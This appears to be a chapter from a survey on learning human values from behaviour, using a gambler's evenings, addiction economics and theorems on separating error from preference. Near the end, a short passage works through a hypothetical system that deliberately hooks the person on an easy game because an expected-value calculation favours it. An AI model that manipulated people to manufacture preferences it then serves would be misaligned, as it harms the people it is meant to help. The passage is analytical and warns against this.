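Defenders of the theory reply that the equation is at fault. Dragone and Raggi argue in *Solving the Milk Addiction Paradox* (2021) that, under the theory, a person following her best plan consumes an amount that depends on her current stock of past consumption. Last period's consumption can stand in for that whole history, so the equation doesn't need next period's. They report that milk no longer looks addictive with this shorter equation. This may well answer the objection from milk, but much of the earlier evidence for rational addiction came from the longer equation, which the theory's defenders no longer recommend.

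### What the theory explains and what it fits

The Norwegian economist Ole Røgeberg has a more basic objection. His *Taking Absurd Theories Seriously* (2004) calls rational addiction theories "empirically unfalsifiable" and says that their supporters justify wildly inaccurate assumptions with ad hoc stories. Nobody can observe Mara's stock, how fast it wears off or how much a bad month added to it, so an economist has plenty of room to choose values that make her behavior optimal. The charge of unfalsifiability still seems odd, because the theory makes a definite prediction about how people respond to future prices, and a commenter on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog objected to similar claims that the theory has no content. But that prediction is only a small part of the theory.

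In *Addiction Classics*, a later assessment, Røgeberg grants that the work succeeded as a contribution to rational choice theory and may have statistical uses. As economists extended the theory, it matched more patterns of consumption. But he sees several reasons to dismiss it as an explanation of how real addicts behave and as a way to judge whether addiction makes them better or worse off. A curve can fit the rise and fall of Mara's gambling even if she planned none of it.

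Gelman (2009), in *Ole Rogeberg writes*, thought Røgeberg made a good case, but Gelman still defended unrealistic models in general. For example, he finds it useful in political science to place voters on a two-dimensional map of opinions, though the map is obviously too simple. Nordberg and Røgeberg (2005), in *A defence of absurd theories in economics*, also defend unrealistic theories, within limits. They argue that a theory with bizarre assumptions can put known facts into a form that economists find easy to handle, but this defense applies only when economists use the theory to work out what those facts imply. By this standard, a tax office could reasonably use rational addiction to forecast revenue from cigarettes, but a value learner would have much less justification for using it to decide that smoking is good for the smoker.

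*Rational addiction theory* (Melberg and Røgeberg, 2010) surveyed academics who had contributed to the theory. A majority considered the literature a success story that shows the power of economic reasoning, but they also believed that the empirical evidence was weak, and they disagreed about what kind of evidence would validate the theory. Melberg and Røgeberg ran the survey because they thought policy makers should know if the researchers regarded the theory as an intellectual game.

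### Smokers who look ahead and still go wrong

Even if the tests had shown conclusively that smokers respond to future prices, it wouldn't follow that smoking is best for them. Gruber and Köszegi (2001) accepted that smokers look ahead, and supported the claim with monthly data on smoking after states had passed tax increases but before these took effect. They then changed one assumption of Becker and Murphy's theory by giving smokers a present bias, so that a smoker who plans to cut down next month no longer wants to when the month comes.

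Present bias changes little about what an observer sees Mara do. In the table, gambling with a heavy history gains her 5 units tonight and does 4 units of harm later. Suppose the real harm is 8, but her present bias makes her count only half of it. She still weighs 5 against 4 and gambles, although she would count this as a loss of 3 units if she were planning a month ahead. In both cases, an expected price rise gives her a reason to cut back early, because she gives the future at least some weight.

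Whether she needs help depends on which of the two accounts is right. If she counts the harm in full, a tax only takes away something she was right to want. If she counts half of it, a tax equivalent to 2 units an evening reduces tonight's gain to 3, which is less than the 4 units of harm she notices, so she stays in and avoids the loss. Gruber and Köszegi call the harms people impose on themselves "internalities", as opposed to externalities, which fall on other people. In *Is addiction "rational"?* they estimated that taking internalities into account raises the best tax on a pack of cigarettes by at least a dollar. A year later, in *A Theory of Government Regulation of Addictive Bads* (Gruber and Köszegi, 2002), they judged that the available evidence fits their account at least as well as it fits rational addiction.

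The future-price test can rule out an addict who never thinks about the future, but it can't distinguish one who plans well from one who plans and then gives in, which is the kind many critics of the theory had in mind.

### What a learner would infer

A learner that used Becker and Murphy's theory would include Mara's stock of past gambling in its description of each evening. The order of the evenings would then matter, and a woman who gambled for 20 evenings and then stopped completely would look to the learner like someone who had crossed a threshold.

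The learner would conclude that Mara prefers the path she is on, given her stock and her circumstances. Unlike the Boltzmann learner, it wouldn't offer her gambling on the ten evenings when she does something else, because it would assume she had good reasons for those choices too. It would treat a ban on gambling as a harm to her and find no reason for a tax to protect her from herself, since under rational addiction a government should intervene only to correct harm to other people.

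This conclusion is weaker than "Mara prefers to be a gambler". Because the stock is harmful, she would be better off with less of it, and she might gladly swap places with a woman who had never started. In Becker and Murphy's model, people can also spend money to make the stock wear off faster, and they spend more when the stock is larger. A learner using the full theory could therefore infer that Mara values therapy, and pay for it on her behalf, while still regarding each evening's gambling as the right choice for that evening. Her self-exclusion would be harder to explain, since someone who always follows her best plan has no obvious reason to bar herself from a site when she could just not open it.

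The learner would also accept some strange preferences. Becker and Murphy use what they call a weak concept of rationality, which doesn't rule out extreme impatience. Even someone who gave no weight to the future would qualify, though Becker and Murphy ask whether such a person should be called rational. If Mara gambles because she neglects next year, the learner treats that neglect as one of her preferences and helps her act on it.

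### Choosing well and being unhappy

Critics had complained that theories of this kind imply that addicts are happy, although real addicts are often discontented and depressed. Becker and Murphy replied that people often become addicted because they are unhappy. A death or divorce lowers a person's utility and makes drinking more attractive. The drinker is unhappy, but in the theory she would be even unhappier if someone stopped her.

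The table has the same structure. With a heavy gambling history, Mara gets 2 units from an evening of gambling, while a woman who has never gambled gets 8 from staying at home. Gambling is still Mara's best option, because a quiet evening would now give her −3. The theory doesn't support a learner concluding from her 20 evenings that gambling makes her happy, because her choices depend only on the difference between the options. She would behave the same way if gambling were a delight and a quiet evening merely pleasant.

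A psychological hedonist could accept all of this and say that Mara gambles to escape the −3, since avoiding pain is one of the two things hedonists think everyone wants. Becker and Murphy's theory allows that reading but doesn't require it, because a utility function, like a reward function, doesn't specify why a person wants something. They apply the same equations to a man who becomes more religious every year as to a heroin user, and the equations would hold whether the man was seeking a feeling or simply believed in God.

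## Models that treat compulsive use as a mistake

Gruber and Köszegi added present bias to Becker and Murphy's theory, which lets the learner interpret Mara's evenings as a mistake. Other researchers' models also treat compulsive use as a mistake, but the researchers disagree about what goes wrong at nine in the evening, and so about what would help her.

### Mara's plans and Mara's evenings

Suppose an evening of gambling gives Mara 6 units of value that night and takes away 10 the next day, when she has to face the lost money. She counts whatever happens now in full and whatever happens later at half its value. Tonight she weighs a gain of 6 against a loss of 5, gets a net gain of 1, and gambles. When she thinks about tomorrow evening, both the gain and the loss are in the future, so she gets 3 − 5 = −2 and plans to stay in. But when tomorrow evening comes, the 6 counts in full again, and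 she gambles.

A learner that models this bias can undo the halving. It adds up the outcomes at full weight, 6 − 10 = −4, and concludes that an evening of gambling is worth 4 units less to Mara than a quiet one. This is the evening's long-run value, which gives immediate outcomes no extra weight.

The bets alone don't favor this reading over the earlier one. With α still at 0.69, a perceived gain of 1 predicts 20 evenings of gambling out of 30, just as a real gain of 1 does for a learner that assumes Mara is noisily rational. The two learners make different predictions about choices she makes in advance. Suppose an app asks her every morning whether to unblock the gambling site that evening, then holds her to her answer. If she has the present bias, she values that evening's gambling at −2 when she answers, so the odds of a yes are 1 to 4 and she says yes on about 6 mornings out of 30, compared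 with about 20 if she is noisily rational.

If the learner sees both kinds of choice, it doesn't need to know exactly how strong the bias is. If it assumed that Mara gives later outcomes 80% weight instead of 50%, it would infer a gain of 15 and a cost of 17.5 from the same answers, for a long-run value of −2.5. Any positive weight gives a negative long-run value, because shrinking the gain and the cost in the same proportion doesn't change which is larger.

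### Foreseeing the lapse

Economists divide people with a present bias into naive and sophisticated. If Mara is naive, she expects to follow her plan tomorrow and is surprised every evening when she doesn't. If she is sophisticated, she knows that at nine o'clock gambling will look like a gain of 1. Today she values that evening at −2, so she would accept up to 2 units of inconvenience now to prevent it, and self-exclusion makes sense for her. A later section covers how many real people take up such arrangements.

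If Mara is naive and doesn't expect to lapse, she has no reason to protect herself against lapsing. So a learner shouldn't treat a person's failure to sign up for self-exclusion as proof that she is happy gambling.

### The donut store and the cafe

Evans and colleagues built a learner that estimates a person's preferences and biases together. They started from the Boltzmann formula and gave an outcome d steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kd), where k measures the strength of the bias. With k at 1, an outcome one step away gets half weight and an outcome two steps away gets a third. The weight drops steeply at first and then levels off, a pattern called hyperbolic discounting. Someone who discounts this way takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days.

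The value that goes into the formula for an action a, taken at a delay of d, is then:

EU(a, d) = U(a)/(1 + kd) + expected value of EU(a′, d + 1)

U(a) is the reward she gets when she takes action a, and a′ is the action she expects to take next. She chooses her current action at delay d = 0. The two types of people differ only in how they predict a′. A naive person expects to choose it as she would now, at delay d + 1. A sophisticated person expects to choose it at delay 0, because it will be immediate by then.

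Evans and colleagues applied this to someone walking across a small map to find a place to eat. The shortest route to a vegetarian cafe runs past a donut store, and an identical donut store is nearer to the starting point. Each restaurant gives one reward on arrival and another a step later, so a donut can be pleasant at first and unpleasant afterward. As an invented example, suppose a donut is worth +10 on arrival and −8 a step later, the cafe is worth +5 both times, and k is 1.

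| | Nearer donut store | Donut store on the way | Cafe, short route | Cafe, long route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps from the start | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Value seen from the start | 0.90 | 0.67 | 1.34 | 1.06 |
| Value seen from the door of the second donut store | – | 6.00 | 2.92 | – |
| Value with no discounting | 2 | 2 | 10 | 10 |

The naive walker takes the short route to the cafe because 1.34 is the highest value she sees. At the door of the donut store, a donut is worth 6.00 to her and the cafe 2.92, so she goes in. The sophisticated walker knows that the short route will end with a donut, which is worth only 0.67 to her at the start, so she takes the long route. If there were no long route, she would go straight to the nearer donut store.

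The naive walker's path is informative because it is a poor plan whatever she wants. If she wanted a donut, she could have bought one closer by, and if she wanted the cafe, she should have kept walking. The learner can explain the path only by assuming a lot of random error or a naive present bias. If the explanation is bias, she must value the cafe more than the donut, since she set out for it, but not by enough to resist the donut.

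If the long way round leads past a closed noodle shop, the walker may also have taken it because they wanted noodles and didn't know the shop was closed. Because several explanations can fit the same route, the learner assigns a probability to every combination of rewards, beliefs, type of bias, strength of bias and amount of noise.

Evans and colleagues then gave the learner three trips by the same person, who ate donuts on two of them and reached the cafe on the third. The learner assigned a probability of 0.59 to her preferring the cafe. A learner without the bias in its model inferred that she preferred donuts and treated the cafe trip as noise. The 0.59 is close to even odds, and it rises if the designer assumes in advance that people make fewer random errors. Still, the result shows that a learner can infer a preference for the option a person chose less often.

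### What people made of the same paths

Evans and colleagues checked these inferences against human judgment. They showed the paths to 120 people and asked them to rate several explanations, including a wish for variety and a simple preference for donuts or a long walk. People gave the highest ratings to the explanation that the walker had given in to temptation when she took the short path, and that she was avoiding temptation when she took the long one.

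These people had help, though, because they knew that the walker had accurate information and had seen two earlier trips that suggested she liked the cafe. In a second experiment, 71 people saw one of the paths without that background and wrote their own explanations. They mentioned false beliefs and plain preferences more often than temptation. For example, one person suggested that the walker hadn't known about the nearer donut store. The learner also ranked temptation below false beliefs and preferences, since only a narrow range of rewards would make a tempted person walk exactly that way.

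In a third experiment, 50 people saw the three trips, and 54% concluded that the walker preferred the cafe. The margin of error was 7 points, so the result is compatible with an even split. The experiments show that people readily think of temptation when they already have a reason to believe that someone wants something else. They are much weaker evidence that people, or learners, can detect temptation from a few choices alone. Evans and colleagues want a better standard than other people's guesses.

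### Alice's nine days

Steinhardt and Evans ran a similar comparison on procrastination. Alice has nine days to finish a somewhat tedious task, such as writing a paper. Each day she can wait or work, and working lowers her utility by 1 unit. She later receives a reward R for working, which shrinks very slightly with each day of delay. She waits for eight days and does the task on the ninth.

A fully rational Alice would do the task on the first day if R is worth the effort, and otherwise never do it. Her behavior makes sense if she has Mara's bias. Suppose R is 3. Working today is worth −1 + 1.5 = 0.5 to her, while working tomorrow is worth half of (3 − 1), which is 1. So she waits, and makes the same comparison the next day. The ninth day is her last chance, so she compares 0.5 with 0 for not doing the task, and works.

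One learner in the comparison assumed that Alice was rational apart from random noise. After she had waited six days, it assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the task. When she finished at the last moment, it attributed all nine days of her behavior to noise, and its estimate of R returned to roughly its starting value. The other learner allowed for hyperbolic discounting and never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

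The timing would matter in practice, because an assistant that gave up on Alice's paper on day six, believing she had lost interest, would have given up on something she was about to do.

### Cues that switch off choice

In the present-bias models, Mara still weighs gains and costs at nine o'clock, but she gives them the wrong weights. Bernheim and Rangel (2004), in *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes*, proposed that on some evenings she doesn't weigh them at all. In their model, a person is usually in a "cold" state, in which she considers all her options and their consequences. A cue, such as a bar she used to drink in, can put her into a "hot" state, in which she uses the substance regardless of her preferences. Past use makes her more sensitive to cues. In the cold state she knows this and takes it into account, for instance by avoiding the bar.

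Bernheim and Rangel (2005), in *From neuroscience to public policy*, argued for this model partly from how people quit. In 2000, 70% of American smokers said they wanted to stop completely and 41% stopped for at least a day trying to quit, but only 4.7% stayed off cigarettes for more than three months. People often relapse after withdrawal has passed, when the hardest part of quitting is over, and they are more likely to relapse near reminders of past use. Becker and Murphy attributed soldiers' heroin use in Vietnam to stress. Bernheim and Rangel suggest that the soldiers who came home also left behind the surroundings that triggered it.

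Bernheim and Rangel also give weight to what addicts say. Many addicts describe their past use as a mistake, meaning that they would have been better off both then and later if they had acted differently. Some say so even while using. Bernheim and Rangel cite a man who rushed out to find heroin while knowing that doing so was disastrous for him.

A learner using this model would exclude the hot evenings before estimating Mara's values. Suppose that on 15 of her 30 evenings an advertisement for the gambling site appears on her phone and puts her into a hot state, so she gambles on all 15. On the other 15 she is cold, gambling on 5 and staying in on 10. Her odds of gambling on a cold evening are 1 to 2, so with α at 0.69 the learner infers that gambling is worth about 1 unit less to her than a quiet evening. This is the opposite of what it inferred from all 30 evenings.

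This depends entirely on the learner knowing which evenings were hot. If it called an evening hot whenever Mara gambled, no amount of gambling could count as evidence that she likes it. It needs an independent sign, like the advertisement, and a reason to think that the sign takes away her choice instead of just reminding her of something she enjoys. *A Foundation for Cue-Triggered Behavior* develops a more general model of the same kind and similarly concludes that fully characterizing the model requires combining data on choices with other data.

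Even Mara's choices on cold evenings can mislead a learner. She may avoid the gambling site because opening it would make tomorrow's cues harder to resist, though she'd enjoy gambling if that risk didn't exist. Bernheim and Rangel also hold that addicts sometimes use drugs rationally, so a learner that followed them couldn't treat everything an addict does as a malfunction. *Cue-Triggered Addiction and Natural Recovery* points out that the 2004 model doesn't explicitly cover the many addicts who eventually stop without treatment, and it adds a process through which drug use becomes less rewarding as the person gets older and her self-control gets stronger.

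### Temptation as part of preference

Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *Harmful Addiction*, reject the idea that Mara chooses wrongly at nine o'clock. In their theory she does the best she can, but her options include something that tempts her, and the temptation itself makes her worse off. Her utility depends on what she chooses and also on what she could have chosen:

utility of an evening = max (u + σv) − max (σv)

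Here u is what Gul and Pesendorfer call commitment utility, the value an option would have if it were the only one available, counting its effects on her future. The other term, σv, is the option's temptation. Each "max" is the highest value among her options. Suppose gambling has a commitment utility of −4 and a temptation of 5, and a quiet evening scores 0 on both.

- If Mara gambles, she gets −4 + 5 − 5 = −4.
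- If she stays in while the site is available, she gets 0 + 0 − 5 = −5, because resisting costs her 5.
- If the site is blocked, she gets 0.

So Mara gambles, which is the right choice while the site is open, though she would be better off if it were closed. Gul and Pesendorfer call a choice compulsive when it differs from what the person would have chosen if she could have committed in advance. They call a good addictive when using it makes her more compulsive later. In the formula, past use raises σ. If the temptation was only 3 a few weeks ago, resisting left Mara worse off by 3 and gambling would have left her worse off by 4, so she stayed in.

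In this theory, unlike in present-bias models, self-exclusion can help a person even if it doesn't change what she does. With a temptation of 3, Mara never gambles, but blocking the site would still spare her the 3 units of effort it takes to resist. A learner that judged self-exclusion by whether the person gambled less would miss this benefit.

Gul and Pesendorfer also predict cycles in which a person's drug use rises until she enters rehabilitation, then starts rising again after she leaves. In their model, people who expect to enter soon use more beforehand, since the added temptation won't matter while the drug is out of reach. If Mara gambled every night in the week before her self-exclusion began, a learner shouldn't take that as a sign that she wasn't serious about stopping.

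### One tax, four verdicts

The best way to help Mara depends on which account of her evening is right. The table compares self-exclusion, which blocks the gambling site, with a tax of 2 units on each evening of gambling. It gives her value relative to a quiet evening with no temptation, ignoring random noise and assuming the government keeps the tax revenue.

| What happens at nine o'clock | No intervention | Tax of 2 units | Self-exclusion |
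|---|---|---|---|
| No mistake (rational addiction) | Gambles, +1 | Stays in, 0 | Stays in, 0 |
| Present bias | Gambles, −4 | Stays in, 0 | Stays in, 0 |
| Hot state | Gambles, −4 | Gambles, −6 | Stays in, 0 |
| Temptation | Gambles, −4 | Stays in, −5 | Stays in, 0 |

If Mara is present-biased, the tax keeps her at home and saves her 4 units, as in Gruber and Köszegi's account. If she is in a hot state, she pays the tax and gambles anyway, so Bernheim and Rangel warn that taxes on addictive goods can do harm and that policies shouldn't add to addicts' money troubles. Under Gul and Pesendorfer's theory, the tax makes gambling bad enough that Mara resists, but resisting leaves her worse off than gambling did before the tax. They prove that a tax can never make a person better off if she can still afford the tempting option.

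This last result depends on the tax not reducing the temptation. If the tax also lowered the temptation of gambling from 5 to 3, Mara would stay in with a payoff of −3, which is better than the −4 she started with. Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge that taxes can help in a more general version of their model. In *Temptation and Taxation* (2010), Krusell, Kuruşçu and Smith studied people tempted to spend instead of save, and found that subsidizing savings improves their welfare because it makes giving in less attractive.

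Evidence on how smokers see such taxes is limited. Gul and Pesendorfer cite a 2002 poll in Connecticut in which 66% of smokers opposed a 61-cent rise in the cigarette tax and 32% supported it, while 78% of non-smokers supported it. They count this against Gruber and Köszegi's model, which implies that smokers should vote for a tax of at least a dollar a pack. But Gruber and the economist Sendhil Mullainathan found that smokers were happier after cigarette taxes rose. Gul and Pesendorfer reply that people are also glad to have had an operation once the pain is over, even if its benefit was too small to justify the pain. Neither finding settles much, because smokers who dislike paying more would oppose the tax under several of these theories.

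### Why the planner should count

A learner that infers −4 for Mara has assumed that she is right in the morning and wrong at nine in the evening. The data show only that she ranks gambling one way in advance and the opposite way in the moment.

In *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, Peysakhovich (2019) simulated people with two decision systems, a fast one that likes donuts and a slow one that prefers kale smoothies but needs effort to overrule the fast one. A learner that assumed a single rational chooser concluded that these people liked donuts, since anyone who started near one ate it. It would therefore have given them donuts when they were better off with nothing. A learner that used the correct two-system model found that only the fast system liked donuts. Peysakhovich says that his approach gives a clear measure of whether someone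 is better off, provided that the slow system's goals are the person's true ones. He adds that in hyperbolic discounting models, a designer still has to decide which moment's preferences should count.

One reason to side with the planner is that Mara agrees with the planner most of the time. Every morning she takes the planner's view of all the evenings to come, and the next day she bears the loss of 10 after the gain of 6 has passed. She thinks gambling that night is a good idea only at nine o'clock. She also tries to bind herself to the planner's choice, and addicts who call their use a mistake take the planner's side too.

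Gul and Pesendorfer argue from everyday judgment. A man throws away his last cigarettes, then visits a friend, who offers him one. The friend's wife objects that the man was trying to quit. The friend answers that only yesterday's self wanted to quit, and today's self came to visit. Most people would find this a poor excuse. Someone who thinks of a person as a series of selves can reply that the friend did wrong by harming the man's future self, who will have the health problems. But Gul and Pesendorfer observe that, on this view, the friend would be just as much at fault if the man had never tried to quit.

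The argument against favoring Mara's plan over her later choice is that she makes the plan before she experiences the evening. The 6 units are real at nine o'clock, but she counts them as 3 when she plans. Her loss tomorrow is real too, but it isn't obvious that a person must care about tomorrow as much as tonight, and Becker and Murphy would count Mara's impatience as one of her preferences. Plans also aren't always wiser than impulses. A man might resolve every night to get up at five and work, then stay in bed every morning and have breakfast with his children. His choices have the same pattern as Mara's, so a learner with a present-bias model would conclude that having breakfast with his children was a mistake.

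Gul and Pesendorfer try to avoid choosing between selves by treating Mara as one person whose choices are all correct for the situation in which she makes them. Her sign-up shows that she prefers having the site blocked to having it open, and her gambling shows that, once it is open, she prefers giving in to resisting. A referee of their article objected with the story of Odysseus, who had himself tied to the mast of his ship and then shouted for his crew to release him. At that moment he would presumably have been happier untied. Gul and Pesendorfer answer that how someone feels at one moment has little to do with whether he is better off, since surgery hurts but can still leave a patient better off.

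Gul and Pesendorfer's approach works only if people predict their own behavior correctly. They say it makes no sense for naive people, who turn down commitment because they wrongly expect to behave well. Many of the smokers who tried to quit and relapsed within three months may have been naive in this way, although some may have thought a small chance of success was worth the effort. If Mara is naive, the designer has to decide which of her choices to treat as evidence of her values. Some philosophers would look to what she approves of on reflection, a view discussed in the section on reflective endorsement.

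A designer who can't decide between the two views could give some weight to each. Mara's gambling then counts as a loss if its long-run value of −4 gets more than a fifth of the weight and the evening's +1 gets the rest, so even someone fairly doubtful about the planner could conclude that she would be better off not gambling. If tomorrow's cost were 7 instead of 10, gambling would be worth +2.5 at nine o'clock and −1 in the long run, and the planner's view would need more than about 71% of the weight to reach the same conclusion. Most people who gamble have much less trouble with it than Mara, and for many of them the learner's answer will depend on how much its designer trusts plans over impulses.

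## Why behavior alone cannot separate error from preference

Two very different women could behave as Mara did that month. One is noisily rational and values an evening of gambling 1 unit more than a quiet one. The other has a present bias and loses 4 units every time she gambles. Both gamble on about two evenings in three, as calculated earlier, so a learner could watch Mara for ten years without finding out which of the two she is.

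Asking every morning whether to unblock the gambling site, as Mara's app does, would distinguish these two women, because the present-biased one usually says no. But a woman who makes the opposite mistake would also fit the new data. Suppose gambling really is worth 1 unit more to her, but every morning she feels guilty and underrates it by 3 units. She would mistakenly say no on most mornings and then gamble on most evenings.

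### Splitting behavior into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that there is always another explanation of this kind. They describe a person as a planner applied to a reward function. A planner is any rule that takes a reward function and returns behavior, so it contains all of the person's skill, biases and lapses. The behavior it returns is a policy, which covers what the person would do in every situation she could face:

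p(R) = π

Here p is the planner, R the reward function and π the policy. The learner has to infer R but can observe only π. Armstrong and Mindermann make this task as easy as possible by assuming that the learner has a perfect description of π. It can already predict everything Mara will ever do, so watching her longer would give it no new information. It still has to find a planner and a reward function that together produce π.

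They prove that every reward function fits the behavior π, given some planner. The one-line proof is to choose the planner that ignores the reward function and always returns π. Even the claim that Mara values cold showers above everything else is consistent with all 30 of her evenings under some planner. The same is true of a reward function that counts only pleasure, so a learner with no assumptions about planners could neither establish nor rule out that people want only pleasure.

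The theorem also applies to Mara's regret and her self-exclusion, because a complete policy includes what she says and signs. When she says she wishes she had stayed in, the learner still needs an assumption about whether people say such a thing because it is true, out of politeness, or because they are tired.

This ignorance can lead the learner to choose badly. A result that Armstrong and Mindermann take from work on corrupted reward signals implies that, whatever the learner does, some reward function makes its choice at least half as bad as the worst one available.

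### Three explanations that always fit

Armstrong and Mindermann give three planner-reward pairs that fit any behavior at all:

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about Mara |
|---|---|---|
| Returns her actual behavior, whatever the reward | Zero for everything | She wants nothing |
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants exactly what she does and never errs |
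| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She hates everything she does and always errs |

Nobody would believe any of these about a real person, but the learner can't dismiss them as absurd, because that takes a judgment about people that it hasn't been able to get from the behavior. Excluding the absurd pairs would also leave plenty of sensible ones that disagree. Becker and Murphy describe an addict who chooses well, while Gruber and Köszegi describe one who gives in. Both accounts are sensible, and economists have argued over them for decades.

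### Why preferring simple explanations doesn't help

Infinitely many curves pass through any set of points on a graph, and scientists choose among them by preferring simple ones. A learner could likewise prefer simple planner-reward pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

Suppose the shortest program that reproduces all of Mara's behavior is a million bits long. Any pair that explains her behavior becomes such a program once we add a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward function, so no pair can be much shorter than a million bits. The pair on which she wants nothing is only slightly longer than that, because it consists of the program for her behavior, a short wrapper that turns the program into a planner, and a reward function that is always zero. The other two pairs in the table are just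 as easy to build. So the sensible explanation can be at most slightly shorter than the absurd ones.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that a sensible pair does worse than tie. Such a pair has to specify how large each of a person's biases is, including how the size varies. In one well-known experiment, how much people would pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as an error. Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behavior, and some participants in a study of a famous decision puzzle changed their minds about the rational answer after hearing an argument. So any division of Mara's behavior into wishes and mistakes includes information about the person who made it.

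Even if the learner somehow excluded the absurd pairs, it would face a harder problem. Take whatever pair is correct for Mara, reverse every value in the reward function, and reverse the planner so that it pursues the opposite of what it is given. The two reversals cancel:

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

The reversed pair predicts exactly the same behavior as the correct pair and is only a couple of minus signs longer. If the correct pair describes a woman who dislikes gambling but often gives in to it, the reversed pair describes one who loves gambling but often fails to do it. A learner that relied on simplicity would have almost no reason to prefer either pair.

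Simplicity also depends on the programming language, and in a contrived language the sensible pair could be the shortest. So the argument applies only to languages in which basic steps, like adding a minus sign, take little space. Armstrong and Mindermann also considered measures that count a program's running time and found that the same trick works. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be similarly complex would exclude the pairs in the table, but not a mixture that uses one of those pairs in some situations and another in the rest.

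### A learner that can change the person

The ambiguity matters more if the learner can influence Mara as well as watch her. Armstrong and Mindermann mention systems that show people manipulative advertisements and then conclude from the purchases that people really like the products. The same purchases could come from a rational person who wants the product or from a person whose judgment the advertisement overrode.

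A system that gives some weight to both readings may have a reason to override people on purpose. Suppose the system estimates that leaving Mara alone is worth 50 units, but it could instead hook her on a game that is very easy to win. Hooking her is worth 100 units if the new craving counts as what she really wants, and 48 if it doesn't. Even if the system thinks there is only a 5% chance that the craving counts, hooking her has an expected value of 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 48 = 50.6 units. That is more than 50, so the system hooks her.

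### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem applies to a learner that assumes nothing about planners, which can't rule out any reward function from behavior alone. Once the designer chooses a planner, such as the noisily rational one, behavior does provide evidence for or against reward functions, so the theorem doesn't show that learning values from behavior is hopeless.

People often agree about when someone has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the theorem applies to people too, so people must share assumptions beyond simplicity that they didn't learn from observation. The two call these normative assumptions, and hope that a few of them plus a lot of data would be enough. Armstrong has since looked for such assumptions in people's meta-preferences, discussed in the section on reflective endorsement.

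Looking inside the person might also help. In one of their examples, a woman with a strong poker hand calls her opponent's bet. She may want the money and expect to win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and expect to lose because he seems so confident. She calls either way, but she judges her chances from the cards in the first case and from his manner in the second. An observer who could see which she was relying on would know what she wanted, but would first have to know which parts of her thinking represented the cards and which represented his manner, and nobody can yet read a brain that way.

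### The smoker who always smokes

If a person chooses optimally, an observer can resolve much of the uncertainty about her reward function by watching her in enough different environments. If she makes mistakes, the observer cannot separate her errors from her preferences by watching her behavior alone.

Suppose a smoker named Bob would smoke in nearly any circumstances. A learner might predict that he would still smoke if cigarettes cost more, if he changed jobs or if he moved to another town. Either a strong preference for smoking or a strong addiction could produce this pattern. Consistency across situations is good evidence that the cause lies in Bob and not in his surroundings, but it doesn't show whether the cause is a value.

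The problem can begin before the learner estimates any values. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a video in which someone attacks a pilot, who hits back by reflex. Labeling the punch as an action treats the reflex as evidence of what the pilot wants. Inverse reinforcement learning can't correct the label, because it doesn't observe the mental processes between the pilot's values and his movement. Similarly, recording "Bob chose a cigarette" assumes that he made a choice.

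### When the learner knows the bias exactly

Knowing exactly which bias a person has may not be enough to separate error from preference. Skalse and Abate proved this for people who don't discount at a constant rate, including hyperbolic discounters, even when the learner has the correct model of the bias and unlimited data.

The paper's example is a gym where buying a membership is worth −1, exercising is worth −16, and having exercised brings +30 one step later. Going home is worth 0 at any point. Like the walker near the donut store, the person gives the next step half weight and the one after that a third. At the front desk, buying and then exercising looks worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so she buys. Once she has the membership, exercising looks worth −16 + 15 = −1, so she goes home if she is naive.

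Now take a different reward function, on which buying is a small pleasure and exercise feels good but leaves her with an injury:

| | Buying | Exercising | Afterward | Buying looks better than leaving by | Exercising looks better than leaving by | Total if she exercises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise is good for her | −1 | −16 | +30 | 1 | −1 | 13 |
| Exercise is bad for her | +1 | +2 | −6 | 1 | −1 | −3 |

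Both women perceive the same differences in value between their options, so they behave identically, including how often they slip. Even a learner that knows exactly how each woman discounts the future can't tell whether to encourage her to exercise.

Choices reveal only the differences in value between the options in each situation. Adding the same amount to every option in a situation doesn't change the choice there, although other rewards must shift to keep choices elsewhere the same. If people discount at a constant rate, these hidden amounts cancel when the learner works out the best plan. With hyperbolic discounting they don't, because the person weighs the future differently from the learner, which looks for the best long-run plan. Skalse and Abate proved that in almost any environment with a limited number of steps, and for nearly any constant rate the learner might use, every reward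 function has a counterpart that produces the same behavior in a hyperbolic discounter but a different best plan.

The theorem allows any reward function, including strange ones, so real cases may be ambiguous less often than it suggests. If the learner knew that a membership costs 1 unit and that buying it is otherwise neutral, it could reject the second row. Likewise, Mara's answers to the morning question reveal her bias only if the learner assumes that answering is neither pleasant nor unpleasant in itself. If she enjoys feeling virtuous when she says no, she could give the same answers even if she is right to gamble.

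### Learning the bias from data

A designer who doesn't know people's biases might try to learn them from data. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, trained a neural network to act as the planner. They simulated people moving around small maps with seven rewarding or unpleasant squares. Some of these people were optimal, while others were short-sighted, present-biased, overconfident or underconfident, with and without random noise. The score was the share of the possible reward that a machine would earn by acting on what it had inferred, averaged over all these people:

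| What the learner assumed | Score |
|---|---|
| People are optimal | 67.0% |
| People are noisily rational | 79.7% |
| People plan the same way in every task, and their rewards are known in some tasks | 89.5% |
| People plan the same way in every task, and are close to optimal | 86.4% |
| People plan the same way in every task | 2.6% |

Learning a person's bias worked better than assuming the wrong one, but only with an additional assumption. Without it, the learner couldn't distinguish a person who heads for the squares she likes best from one who heads for the squares she likes least, and it recovered almost nothing about her preferences. Yet it predicted behavior better than the other learners. On new maps, it correctly predicted 72.4% of an optimal person's moves, compared with 63.6% for the learner that started from the assumption that people act near-optimally. Judging these learners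 by their predictions would therefore have misled a designer about which one had learned what people wanted.

The flexible planner also scored lower when people acted optimally. The neural network trained on known rewards scored 86.9%, compared with 98.1% for an exact planner. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the bias, at least with the methods of the time.

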